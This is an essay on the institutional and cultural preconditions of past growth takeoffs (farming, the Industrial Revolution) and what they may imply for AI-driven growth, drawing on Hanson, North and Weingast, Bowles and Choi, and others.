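# Institutional and Cultural Prerequisites of Past Growth Takeoffs and Their Counterparts for AI

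## How growth has sped up before, and what institutions have to do with it

Through most of human history, economic output grew too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Growth has sped up dramatically at least twice, once after people took up farming roughly ten thousand years ago and again with the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Property, government, finance, skills and beliefs also changed both times, and scholars still argue over which of those changes made faster growth possible and which merely came with it. The question now matters more in practice because a number of researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up growth again. If faster growth in the past could not begin until laws, states, banks and ways of thinking had changed, growth from AI may also be delayed until they change again.

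The increase in growth that came with industrialization looks small in annual figures but compounds over decades. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), incomes in Sweden and Britain rose and fell between the early fourteenth and early eighteenth centuries with almost no overall growth, even though the printing press and Newton's laws of motion appeared in that period. Over the past two hundred years, income per person in the two countries has grown by about 1.5 percent a year. At close to 2 percent, the usual rate in industrialized countries since then, income doubles over a working life.

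### Three growth modes and a possible fourth

A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate, and a takeoff is the shift from one mode to a much faster one. The main attempt to measure these modes is *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998, revised 2000). Hanson took estimates of total world output over two million years and looked for the smallest set of steady growth rates that would reproduce them, and his preferred fit has three.

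| Mode | Output doubles every | Growth per year | Came to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | about 2 million B.C. |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | about 4900 B.C. |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | about 2020 |

The last row looks wrong, since the world economy has never grown by 11.6 percent a year. The explanation lies in how Hanson joined the modes together. He used a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. The elasticity of substitution describes how easily one input can replace another; when it is low, the scarcest input limits output. If x is what the old mode produces and y what the new one produces, total output is

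C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, the outputs of the old and new modes add up. When a is very large, the total follows whichever is bigger, so the economy switches abruptly once the new mode overtakes the old. As a falls toward zero, the transition lengthens without limit. The best-fitting values of a were 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. Hanson explains the difference by how much the old and new modes competed. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labor, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry gave farms better tools. On this account, the industrial takeoff was only half finished in 2000, when output was doubling about every 15 years.

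Growth since then has not supported the 6.3-year doubling time. At the crossover in 2020, the formula implies growth at the average of the farming and industrial rates, about 5.5 percent a year. World output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, according to figures from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which is less than 4 percent a year. Hanson also tried a simpler model that adds four exponentials. It fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7, and gives an industrial doubling time of 15 years. However, it includes an extra mode, doubling every 58 years, that he found hard to interpret.

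The early numbers deserve little trust. Economists have direct estimates of world output only for the last century or two. For earlier dates, Hanson relied on a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who estimated output from population by assuming that people lived close to subsistence. De Long's figures for before 10,000 B.C. went back to forty-year-old speculation, so Hanson replaced them with two population estimates he chose himself. He used about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million sometime between 1 million and 500,000 B.C., a date he entered as 750,000 B.C. His growth rate for the hunting era depends largely on those two estimates.

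Hanson then asked how fast a fourth mode would be if it resembled the others. The doubling time shrank by a factor of about 240 from hunting to farming and about 150 from farming to industry. For a third factor, he compared hunting with animal evolution, in which the largest brain size doubled about every 34 million years, and got about 160. Dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Economists usually call growth explosive when world output grows by at least 30 percent a year, about ten times the rate of recent decades. At two weeks per doubling, output would multiply by tens of millions in a year. There would also be little warning. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first slightly raises the growth rate in 2041, and within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

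In the abstract of the final version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century, and even that may overstate the evidence. Three speed-ups are a tiny sample, and one of them concerns brains. The four-exponential model gives a doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The predicted dates also vary widely. One method puts the next takeoff in 1976 or 1996, and others put it between 2067 and 2120. Hanson's one real test was to fit each model to data up to 1900 and predict how much the economy would grow by 2000. The economy grew 37-fold, while the simple sum predicted 35-fold and the CES version, which yields the two-week figure, predicted 22-fold. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the extrapolation a reasonable best guess but concedes that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

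Some researchers doubt that there were separate growth modes. In Open Philanthropy's account, growth has on average sped up as the human economy has become larger, through a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. If this loop accelerated growth steadily, eighteenth-century Britain didn't need to remove any barrier for growth to speed up, and laws and beliefs may have had little to do with the timing. A sudden jump would instead mean that something had removed a barrier to growth. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel reviews the premodern evidence and judges the data too poor to favor either explanation.

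Hanson's model does not include law or custom. To explain why faster growth did not come sooner, he suggests that a growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. He also looked for something that was already growing at the industrial rate before industry took over, and found a candidate in scientific journals. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He infers, "though only weakly," that the new mode may have been a new way of spreading knowledge through networks of specialists. Journals and learned societies are organizations with their own rules, so this possible source of industrial growth resembles an institution, even though his model leaves institutions out.

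### Institutions, culture and two kinds of growth

The standard definition of institutions comes from the economic historian Douglass North, whose *Institutions* (1991) describes them as "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic, and social interaction." These constraints can be formal, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, or informal, such as taboos, customs and codes of conduct. His *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* gives a shorter definition, "the rules of the game in a society." These rules matter for growth because they set people's incentives. For example, a farmer who expects to keep the harvest has a reason to drain the field.

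Culture is harder to define. Hodgson (2021), in *Culture and institutions*, a review of the economic historian Joel Mokyr's book *A Culture of Growth*, discusses Mokyr's definition of culture as beliefs, values and preferences that can affect behavior, are passed on socially rather than genetically, and are shared by some part of society. For Mokyr, culture exists entirely in the mind and is to some extent a matter of choice, whereas institutions set incentives that each person takes as given. Patent law is thus an institution, while the conviction that people can and should improve machines is part of culture. Hodgson thinks this distinction is too sharp. He argues that a belief several people hold, such as that it is raining, is not culture just because they all hold it; they must also believe that the others do. He also points out that people do not choose the culture they are born into.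 Some economists go further and treat culture and informal institutions as the same thing. The distinction is still worth keeping because a parliament can repeal a law in an afternoon but cannot change people's beliefs that quickly.

State capacity is a government's ability to raise taxes, enforce law and carry out its policies. A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because whoever made it either cannot break it or would be worse off for doing so. Greater state capacity makes it harder for a government to commit credibly to respecting property, since a state strong enough to protect a merchant's goods can also seize them.

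Economists distinguish two kinds of growth, named after Adam Smith and Joseph Schumpeter. Smithian growth comes from wider markets, specialization and better use of existing resources. Safe roads or honest courts can produce it without any new machines, but the gains run out as markets approach their full extent. Schumpeterian growth comes from new knowledge and technology, and it can continue as long as people keep finding new ideas.

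Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 economics prize with Mokyr, turned Schumpeter's idea into a model in 1992. In the model, a firm with the best product patents it and earns a monopoly profit until another firm invents something better. The longer a firm expects to keep its lead, the more it spends on research, but when all firms spend more, the next invention arrives sooner and the lead gets shorter. The balance between these two forces sets the growth rate. The process is disruptive, and in the United States more than a tenth of companies close every year. It also depends on institutions, because patents reward the inventor and some rule or habit has to stop the overtaken firm from getting the better product banned.

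### Four meanings of "prerequisite"

The prize committee honored Mokyr for identifying "the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress." In arguments about takeoffs, people use "prerequisite" to make four different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Mokyr claims that useful knowledge, his term for knowledge of nature and of techniques that can be applied to production, is necessary for a takeoff. A single takeoff without it would refute this, but the claim is hard to test because there has been only one first industrial revolution, and all the countries that industrialized later could copy from it.

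A condition is sufficient if it causes a takeoff by itself. Hardly anyone claims that a single institution or invention is sufficient, and the historical evidence is against it. China had printing by the seventh century and movable type in the eleventh, as Hodgson points out, but no industrial takeoff followed.

Many conditions help growth but can be replaced by others. Reliable courts help trade, for example, but merchants in imperial China, where the legal system offered them little, relied on family and clan networks to enforce contracts. Clans may have worked less well than courts, especially for dealing with strangers, but they did some of the same job. Treating a list of what Britain had in 1760 as a set of requirements overlooks such substitutes.

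Finally, a condition can be rate-limiting, meaning that it currently limits growth and easing any other condition changes little. Economists also call this a binding constraint. Only such a condition sets the pace of a takeoff. A necessary institution that already exists does not slow growth, and when a missing institution can be replaced, people only have to go to the trouble of replacing it.

The condition that most limits growth can change as the economy does. Suppose a factory takes twenty months to design and build and another four to get its permits, so permits are a sixth of the total time. If machines then do the designing and building ten times faster, the whole project takes six months. It is only four times faster overall because permits still take four months, which is now two thirds of the total.

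### Where AI comes in

Few historians name a single technology as the cause of the Industrial Revolution. They point to coal and colonies, high wages that made labor-saving machines worth buying, English law and norms, culture, and sometimes luck. Forecasts of an AI takeoff, by contrast, usually rest on a technology alone. The best defense of this approach is that AI, unlike the steam engine, might take over production and invention themselves. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically. Their conclusion concerns what machines could produce and doesn't settle who would own them, be responsible for them or allow them to be built.

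An AI-driven mode of growth might need new institutions. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software, accounts or machines. It may be unable to do business for itself until the law gives it legal capacity, which is the power to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. In that case, the takeoff could not happen until legislatures acted. Or AI might use existing industrial institutions, with human-owned companies holding the property and signing the contracts. This would require little new law beforehand, but every step that needs a judge, an inspector or a board meeting would still happen at human speed. AI production might also bypass human institutions, by moving to places with looser rules or by replacing courts and contracts with software. The answer may differ between a software firm and a power station.

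Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. METR rates each task by how long it takes people. In its original results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and an update with much longer tasks shows some abilities still improving exponentially. The models' judgment lags behind, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolations from such benchmarks overstate the tasks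 AI reliably handles inside OpenAI by a factor of 33. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put progress at that company at about twice its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Largely because of that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in the AI Futures Project's forecast *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

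## Property and the first states in the move to farming

Farming is only worthwhile if the person who plants the crop gets to keep it. A grower clears the ground, saves seed that the family could have eaten, and waits months for a harvest that sits in one place where everybody can see it. Most hunter-gatherers had rules that made this work unrewarding. Any member of a group could use the group's territory, and anyone who brought in a lot of food at once, such as a large animal or a haul of honey, had to share it.

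The economists Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, describe two men who tried to farm under such rules. The men were Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, and they planted some rice about half a century ago. Other members of the group harvested it, and the two men felt that they had to share the crop with everyone, so they gave up farming. The rules do make sense for people who live by foraging, though. *The economics of early inequality* points out that sharing protects a family when its hunters are injured or unlucky, and that mobile foragers store little food anyway.

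### Farming was not an obvious improvement

The evidence suggests that early farming did not produce far more food than foraging for the same work, so people lacked one reason to change their rules quickly. Bowles compared 15 crops, similar to the earliest ones and grown by simple methods, with the wild foods that five foraging populations collected. An hour of farm work yielded on average 63 percent as many calories as an hour of foraging. This evidence is indirect because it comes from recent peoples, but it probably overstates farming's relative yield, since farmers had long since pushed the surviving foragers off the best land. Overcrowding is not a good explanation for the move to farming either, because the population of the Levant was flat or falling for almost eight centuries before farming began there.

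Farming produced far more food per hectare than foraging. A hectare of early European wheat could supply more than two thirds of the calories for a family of five, while foragers used about 60 square kilometers per family. But land was plentiful and labor scarce, so saving land was not much use in itself. Bowles and Choi argue that farming's real advantage was that it made food easier to own. A family can mark out and guard a small field, a granary or a few goats, but not a herd of wild gazelles.

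### How property and farming support each other

In their model, pairs of people each bring home some food and then have to divide it. The food is worth v. If both people fight over it, each is equally likely to win, and the loser suffers harm c, which is larger than v. Everyone follows one of two strategies. A "Civic" splits food evenly with other sharers but fights anyone known for refusing to share. A "Bourgeois" keeps what he has acquired and fights to defend it. He normally leaves other people's food alone, but with probability m he disputes the other person's claim, by mistake or on purpose.

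Let b be the fraction of the group who are Bourgeois. A Bourgeois does better than a Civic only when b is above

b* = [v(1 − m) + c(1 + m)] / 2c

This threshold is always more than half the group. Suppose the harm from losing a fight is twice the value of the food. If ownership is never in doubt (m = 0), more than three quarters of the group must respect property before a person does better by respecting it too. If people dispute half of all claims (m = 0.5), the threshold rises to 87.5 percent. Anyone who claims private ownership in a group of sharers just gets into fights. New technologies rarely have this problem. A field of barley, for example, yields about the same whether or not the neighbors plant barley too.

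The model then lets people choose between farming and foraging before they divide the food. A farmer has to invest an amount z, for example in seed, and loses it along with the crop if someone takes the crop. Without property rights, this makes farming a worse choice. On the other hand, it is clearer who owns farmed food, so fewer people dispute it. Using the subscript a for agriculture and f for foraging, farming can last only if

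m_a < [2(v_a − v_f) + m_f(v_f + c)] / (v_a + z + c)

where v_a is the crop after setting aside the investment. For example, let foraged food be worth 1 and a lost fight cost 2, and let people dispute half of all claims to foraged food. If farming yields 63 percent as much as foraging and seed amounts to a third of the net crop, farming survives only if people dispute fewer than about 27 percent of claims to crops. That is the limit even when everyone is Bourgeois. Nobody can measure how often prehistoric people quarreled over food, so the dispute rates here are invented, but they show how much extra security farming would have had to offer to make up for its lower yield.

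People therefore gain more from farming when more of their neighbors respect property, and property is in turn easier to sustain when more people farm.

### How rarely the switch happens

No one in the model plans the change. People usually do whatever worked best in the previous period and occasionally try something else, so a group stops sharing only if enough members happen to try private ownership at the same time. If each person has a 30 percent chance of trying it in any period, and more than three quarters of the group must do so, a group of twelve would switch about once in 5,000 periods. For a group of a hundred, the chance in any period is less than one in 10^20.

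Bowles and Choi treat these long waits as evidence for the model, because farming began independently at most about a dozen times among tens of thousands of separate populations. They also concede that chance alone probably can't explain the change in villages of perhaps a hundred families, like those of southwest Asia, and suggest that the villagers may have agreed on new rules. This is a large concession, because southwest Asia has by far the best archaeological evidence and the idea of uncoordinated change works least well there.

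The model does give a reason for the timing. About 11,700 years ago the climate became warmer and less variable, which let some groups settle beside rich sources of food and build up houses and stores. It is easier to tell who owns a house than who owns a migrating herd. Clearer ownership meant that fewer people were needed for a switch and that the first to try it had less to lose.

In 2013, Bowles and Choi published a simulation that included a climate record from Greenland ice and roughly reproduced the dates at which farming appeared. *Analyzing the parameters that made societies likely to adopt agriculture* (Packham 2015) reports that Gallagher, Shennan and Thomas later rebuilt the simulation and ran it a million times with varying assumptions. Farming emerged when people lived in small groups, rarely experimented with new behavior and had property rights that suited farming. Farming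 did not have to be more productive than foraging. Some experimentation was necessary, but when there was too much, people kept changing strategies and only about half of them farmed. The replication shows that the model behaves as its inventors said. The replication is weaker evidence about history, because it is hard to justify exact values for conditions so long ago.

Bowles and Choi have also changed their minds about whether farming or private property came first. The Santa Fe Institute (2013) summarized their view at the time as being that the two evolved together and depended on each other. By 2019 they thought it unlikely that technology had driven the change, or even played an equal part. They now think settled foragers at a few sites came to own houses, stored goods and equipment, and later extended the same ownership rules to crops. At Huaca Prieta on the Peruvian coast, for instance,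 fishing families probably owned their nets and stored goods before they grew lima beans and avocados.

Other groups took only some of the steps toward farming. Native Californians owned boats, fishing gear and bead money but did not farm before Europeans arrived. At Ohalo II, in present-day Israel, settled foragers grew wild cereals 23,000 years ago but then apparently stopped. Archaeologists have found nothing comparable in the area from the next eight thousand years.

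### Why states came later

Governments did not impose farming, because there were no states yet. The dates that Bowles and Choi collected show gaps of thousands of years.

| Region | First domesticated crops (years ago) | First state or early form of one (years ago) | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | 11,500 | 5,500 | 6,000 |
| Northern Peru | 10,000 | 2,200 | 7,800 |
| Mexico | 9,000 | 2,400 | 6,600 |
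| China | 8,000 | 4,100 | 3,900 |
| West Africa (Sahel) | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| South India | 5,000 | 3,200 | 1,800 |

The evidence for an early state in South India is only suggestive. In highland New Guinea, where people were growing yams, bananas and taro more than 7,000 years ago, no state appeared until European colonization.

Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue in *The Origin of the State* that the rise of the first states depended on whether anyone could take farmers' food. Farmers harvest cereals all at once and have to store them for the year, so a tax collector can find the grain, seize some and carry it away. Cassava is harder to take because it can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it, and it rots soon after harvest. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali reject the traditional explanation, which goes back to Adam Smith, that farming produced more food than farmers needed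 and this surplus could feed rulers, soldiers and officials. They argue that when early societies produced more food, their populations grew until the surplus was gone.

On this account, taxation can create a surplus where there was none. If a ruler takes part of the grain, the farming population shrinks at first. Each remaining farmer then has more land and produces more, until the population is stable and total output exceeds what the farmers need, with the difference going to the ruler.

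Stored grain also attracts bandits. In a formal model by Mayshar and colleagues, a state can exist only if its taxes cover the fixed cost of keeping bandits away, which requires cereals to be sufficiently more productive than roots. Farmers in the model are better off under even a selfish ruler than under none, because a ruler, unlike bandits, can commit to a tax rate. Mayshar and colleagues offer no direct evidence about bandits, but their main argument doesn't depend on bandits.

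They tested the theory on records of more than 1,200 precolonial societies, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Simply comparing cereal growers with other societies could mislead, since a powerful ruler might force people to grow cereals. They therefore predicted which societies would grow cereals from how much better the local soil and climate suited cereals than roots. Growing cereals considerably increased the number of levels of political authority, while more productive land had no positive effect. Societies that lived on roots had about as little hierarchy as those that did not farm. Among societies with tax records, taxes were heavier for cereal growers.

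These societies lived thousands of years after the first states, and some unmeasured feature of geography could explain both the cereals and the hierarchy. The exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after Columbus provides the best answer to the second problem, because it changed which crops grew best in a country but not the country's location or terrain. Political hierarchy increased where cereals gained an advantage over roots, but not where land merely became more productive. This is good evidence that the type of crop matters, although it comes from the last thousand years. Counts of dated archaeological sites from before and after the arrival of farming also support the theory, and they are closer in time to the first states.

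### Tax collectors or canal builders

Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, tested a different explanation, that people formed governments to do things they could not do alone. They studied southern Iraq, where rivers have repeatedly changed course. When a river ran nearby, households could irrigate their own fields. After it moved away, they needed canals, which many households had to build together. The land produced little without irrigation, so it was also worth less to anyone who wanted to live off its farmers. If the first rulers had mainly wanted an easy income, states should have been less likely to form in these places. Instead, states formed, people built canals and communities began paying tribute.

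Evidence of tribute alone wouldn't settle the matter, because whoever controls a canal can also charge for the water. The location of the new states is better evidence, since they appeared where cooperation had become more valuable and land less productive. But the result doesn't refute the theory about cereals. Farmers throughout southern Iraq grew grain, so comparisons within the region cannot show whether a state could have arisen on root crops. Cereals may have made it possible to pay for a government, and people may have wanted one because they needed canals. The ruler in the cereal model also provides a public service, protection from bandits.

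### What archaeologists can and cannot find

Archaeologists can date the remains of domesticated plants fairly well, but people may have cultivated wild plants for centuries beforehand. Property rules leave less evidence. At Çatalhöyük, a 9,000-year-old settlement in Turkey, people stored farmed food in hard-to-reach places and displayed their kills in public areas. This suggests that they owned crops privately and shared meat, but other explanations are possible. The property model depends on how often neighbors disputed claims, which excavation cannot reveal.

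Large buildings are also ambiguous evidence of hierarchy. Some researchers took the monuments at Göbekli Tepe, also in Turkey, as a sign that an elite had forced people to settle and farm, but the archaeologist Ofer Bar-Yosef puts the start of farming at least five hundred years before the monuments. Many archaeologists now think that similar early buildings elsewhere were for meetings and rituals. Mayshar and colleagues count ancient temples among their signs of hierarchy, which is riskier than counting palaces.

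Evidence about wealth fits better with a long delay between farming and the state. Bowles and Fochesato (2024), in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, conclude from archaeological evidence from western Eurasia that large and lasting differences in wealth appeared at least four thousand years after farming began. They suggest that strong egalitarian customs had kept earlier differences from lasting. Private ownership of a harvest therefore did not quickly produce a ruling class.

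### What this means for the timing of a takeoff

In the farming takeoff, technology and institutions developed together over thousands of years, and few groups had suitable rules beforehand. Even in the property-first account, only a few settled groups owned houses and stores before they extended ownership to fields and animals. Growth was also slow to speed up. According to *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, early farming populations in the Fertile Crescent grew at about the same rate as hunter-gatherer populations in western North America, and farming's potential for explosive growth is hard to detect until several thousand years later. Hanson estimates that farming became the dominant growth mode around 4900 B.C., more than four thousand years after people first domesticated crops.

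AI probably won't face the same delay over basic ownership. The company that pays for a data center owns it from the start, under laws that long predate data centers. If a new rule is needed, a legislature can pass one that applies to everyone at once. The foragers in the model had to wait for most of their group to change by chance, and Bowles and Choi chose that kind of model because there was no state to impose a new rule.

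Ownership is less straightforward for things that are easy to copy. In their lecture slides *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origin of Private Property*, Bowles and Choi (2018) ask whether a new app or a hit song is more like a cow, which suits private ownership, or a kudu, a wild antelope. AI involves both kinds of goods. A computer chip can have only one owner at a time and is easy to lock up, but a trained model is a file, and anyone who gets hold of it can copy it without taking the original away.

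## Property rights, Parliament and markets in industrial Britain

Early farmers had to worry about neighbors taking the harvest, but a rich merchant in seventeenth-century England had more reason to worry about the king. In 1640 the government of Charles I seized £130,000 in bullion that merchants had put in the Tower of London for safety, and many bankruptcies followed.

In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the best-known institutional account of Britain's rise, North and Weingast argue that the economy could keep developing only once the king had lost the power to change the rules in his own favor. They think he lost it after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when the Dutch ruler William of Orange invaded at the invitation of English aristocrats and James II fled to France.

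### Why the king's promises were worth little

The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, usually spent more than they took in. In 1617 the Crown had revenue of £450,000 and expenses of £486,000. The kings covered such gaps by selling Crown land, which left them with less income the next year, and by finding ways to extract money from their subjects. James I borrowed about £100,000 in London in 1617, for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal, and forced the lenders to renew the loan every year. They got their money back in 1628.

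The Crown also sold monopolies over existing trades such as soap and starch. For established producers, this was worse than a 100 percent tax on profits, because they also lost what they had already invested. Courts and Parliament objected, but the king could dismiss judges and move cases to courts he controlled.

It may seem odd that a king who would need to borrow again cheated his lenders. North and Weingast's explanation is war, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose the king owes D, and good credit is worth B to him every year from next year on. If he values each year at a fraction d of the year before, he gains by repaying only when

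dB / (1 − d) ≥ D

Suppose a king owes 100 and good credit is worth 10 a year to him. If he is secure and his discount factor d is 0.95, he values his credit at 190 and repays. A king who may soon lose his throne hardly cares about later years. If his d is 0.5, he values his credit at only 10 and defaults. Lenders know that a war could put the king in this position, so even in peacetime they charge more interest or refuse to lend.

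### What changed in 1688

A king in that position needs someone who can stop him from defaulting. After 1688 only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it soon gained the right to audit what the government spent. The king could no longer fire judges who ruled against him. Parliament represented wealthy people, who were unlikely to approve a default on their own loans. The threat of removal was believable because Charles I and James II had both lost their thrones. Parliament also gave William enough tax revenue to fight France, so he had less reason to seize anything.

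North and Weingast think Parliament refrained from confiscating property itself because this now required the Crown, both houses and the courts to agree. In 1641, an earlier Parliament had also dismantled the body of officials who enforced royal decrees.

Their main evidence is government borrowing. Debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3 percent of national output to about 40 percent. The government paid 14 percent interest on its first long-term loan in 1693, between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and 3 percent in the 1730s. Lenders were willing to lend far more at lower rates, presumably because they saw less risk.

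In the last step of their argument, North and Weingast treat the government's promise to its lenders as part of a wider commitment to private property, which made investment in general safer. The evidence for this step is much weaker. They point to the growth of banks and securities trading, but concede that data on general economic activity are too sparse for a major test. They also admit that one could plausibly argue that the common law would have restrained the Stuarts without a revolution.

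### Looking for 1688 in the data

The economic historian Gregory Clark challenged that last step in 1996. As Cox (2016) describes his reasoning in *Property Rights*, people who fear confiscation will buy an asset only if it pays a higher return, so returns should have fallen after 1688 if property became safer. If investors had wanted 6 percent on land because of the risk and 5 percent once the risk was gone, a field with the same rent would have sold for 20 percent more.

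Clark looked at land, houses, tithes and private bonds owned by charities between 1540 and 1837 and found no such fall. Returns did not move with any other political event of the seventeenth century either, including the civil war. He concluded that private property had been secure since at least 1600. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, a recent review of the debate, notes that rents in Zeeland, in the Netherlands, did fluctuate in wartime, so the method can detect danger where it exists.

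I would not go as far as Clark about 1600.

The Court of Wards is a reason to doubt Clark's evidence. Until the 1640s it enforced the Crown's right to take custody of underage heirs and their land when the family held the land by feudal military tenure. Bottomley, in *Institutional Change and Property Rights before the Industrial Revolution*, finds that this happened often, that the charges were arbitrary and often heavy, and that they lowered the value of the land. Charities don't leave underage heirs, so Clark's sample may have missed this risk. But the court stopped work four decades before 1688, so it isn't evidence that the revolution of that year made property more secure.

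Interest rates are also hard to interpret. Stephen Quinn studied the loans of one London banker and found that the Revolution seems to have raised rates on private debt, which he attributed to more private borrowers wanting loans. Safer property can raise the price of capital if it makes people keener to invest, so higher rates don't necessarily contradict North and Weingast.

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, examined British government borrowing, North and Weingast's best evidence. They found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability, and that they moved with Dutch rates. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. They conclude that financial markets don't reward institutional reform in the short run.

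This greatly weakens the argument from falling rates, since peace and cheap Dutch money could explain much of the fall. It weakens the argument from the amount borrowed less. Before 1688 the Crown could get only small, short-term loans, and when lenders refuse to lend at all, there is no interest rate to record. But Charles II had borrowed over a million pounds before he stopped payment in 1672, so the contrast with borrowing after 1688 is not absolute.

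The broadest attack is Murrell's *Design and evolution in institutional development* (2017), which examines the Bill of Rights of 1689 and the Act of Settlement of 1701 clause by clause. The clauses that lasted mostly restated existing law, and most of the new ones failed. For instance, Parliament suspended habeas corpus soon after passing the Bill of Rights, and later passed 116 statutes that gutted a ban on servants of the Crown sitting in the House of Commons. The few clauses that were both new and lasting dealt with religion.

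Murrell then collected 58 data series, most of them running from about 1640 to 1760, on things like prices, wages, output, patents and publications. For each he looked for the year k that best divides the series into two periods with different averages:

y_t = α₁ + ε_t before year k

y_t = α₂ + ε_t from year k on

Here y is the quantity measured, the two α's are its averages, and ε is noise. If 1688 transformed England, the breaks should cluster soon afterward. But 29 of the 58 came before 1688, compared with 16 expected if the dates were random. Another 18 fell between 1688 and 1710, about as many as expected by chance.

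The count of 29 overstates the evidence. Ten of those breaks are in growth rates of prices, wages, rents and output, all between 1647 and 1650, and none of the ten is statistically significant. Several of these series also measure nearly the same thing. The 32 significant breaks are better evidence. Thirteen of them, including a rise in output per farm worker around 1670, came before 1688, against an expected nine, so England was already changing. But bread prices are a poor measure of constitutional change, and the series closest to Parliament's own work did break around 1688. The number of acts reorganizing family estates jumped that year, and direct tax revenue jumped in 1689.

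Defenders of 1688 now mostly make narrower claims. Cox accepts that common-law courts had protected ordinary property reasonably well since the thirteenth century, and he doesn't expect a general improvement in 1688. He argues that the Revolution was a turning point for two special kinds of rights, those to trade abroad and those to develop property. Before it, courtiers and members of Parliament had competed to supply development rights. Koyama moves further from the original thesis. He sees the achievement as a solid coalition of elites who roughly agreed on religion, foreign policy and the king's powers, and could therefore keep the peace.

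### Property that was too rigid

The jump in estate acts suggests that Parliament mattered for a different reason. Perhaps English property was already secure enough, but nobody could rearrange it. Dimitruk and Southwood make this case at length in *The secret cause of the industrial revolution*, published in Works in Progress. Parliament used three main kinds of act to rearrange property.

| Kind of act | Obstacle | Remedy | Scale |
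|---|---|---|---|
| Estate act | Family settlements stopped owners from selling, mortgaging or granting long leases | Parliament lifted the restriction for one estate | 3,233 acts, 1689–1830 |
| Enclosure act | Farmers held scattered strips and shared common land | Parliament replaced strips and shared rights with consolidated plots | 3,682 acts, 1600–1815, nearly all after 1688 |
| Turnpike act | Nobody could charge for a better road | A trust improved the road and collected tolls | 20,000 miles of road by 1840 |

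Settlements could be very restrictive. In 1697 Zenobia Hough had a buyer for her houses, fields and water mill near Manchester, but only her husband had the right to manage the property, and he had been missing for 14 years, so she had to petition Parliament. The Duke of Bedford's family also petitioned Parliament, in 1695, to raise money for a dock on its land at Rotherhithe, which was finished by 1700.

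Such petitions had often failed earlier because kings cut sessions short or didn't call Parliament at all. Parliament passed about 25 acts per session between 1660 and 1689, then 50 to 75 in the decades after the Revolution, and eventually 200. Much of the increase came from holding annual sessions of more than a hundred days. A legislature that met regularly is enough to explain this part of the change, without any new respect for property.

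Parliament's power to change property rights fits poorly with North and Weingast, who credit growth to a system in which many people could block a change. Parliament dealt with this difficulty through consent and compensation. For estate acts, it heard the family members affected and broke a settlement only when the heirs could expect to benefit too. For enclosure, it gradually stopped requiring every landowner to agree. It was passing acts with 90 percent support by the 1740s, 80 percent by the 1750s, and 75 percent later in the century.

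Slightly lowering the share of landowners who must agree to a plan can make it much more likely to pass. Suppose a plan affects 20 landowners, and each has a 95 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 agree is only 36 percent, but the chance that at least 18 agree is 92 percent, and at least 15 will almost always agree. Real landowners influence each other, and some hold out for a bigger payment, but requiring unanimity still blocks many plans that nearly everyone wants.

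It is harder to say how much growth this produced. Dimitruk and Southwood report that farm yields rose by roughly 45 percent, while agriculture's share of the workforce fell from 50 percent in 1600 to 30 percent in 1800. Enclosure made it easier to plant clover and turnips instead of leaving fields fallow, so it probably contributed to the higher yields, but better crops and cheaper manure helped too. Estate acts clustered around London and the industrializing northwest, where new uses of land paid best, so the acts were a result of growth as well as a cause of it. The lower thresholds for enclosure also came half a century or more after 1688, which is a long delay if 1688 was the cause.

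Enclosure increased output, but not everyone consented to it. The consent thresholds counted landowners, and some villagers with ill-defined rights to graze animals on the common lost those rights without adequate compensation.

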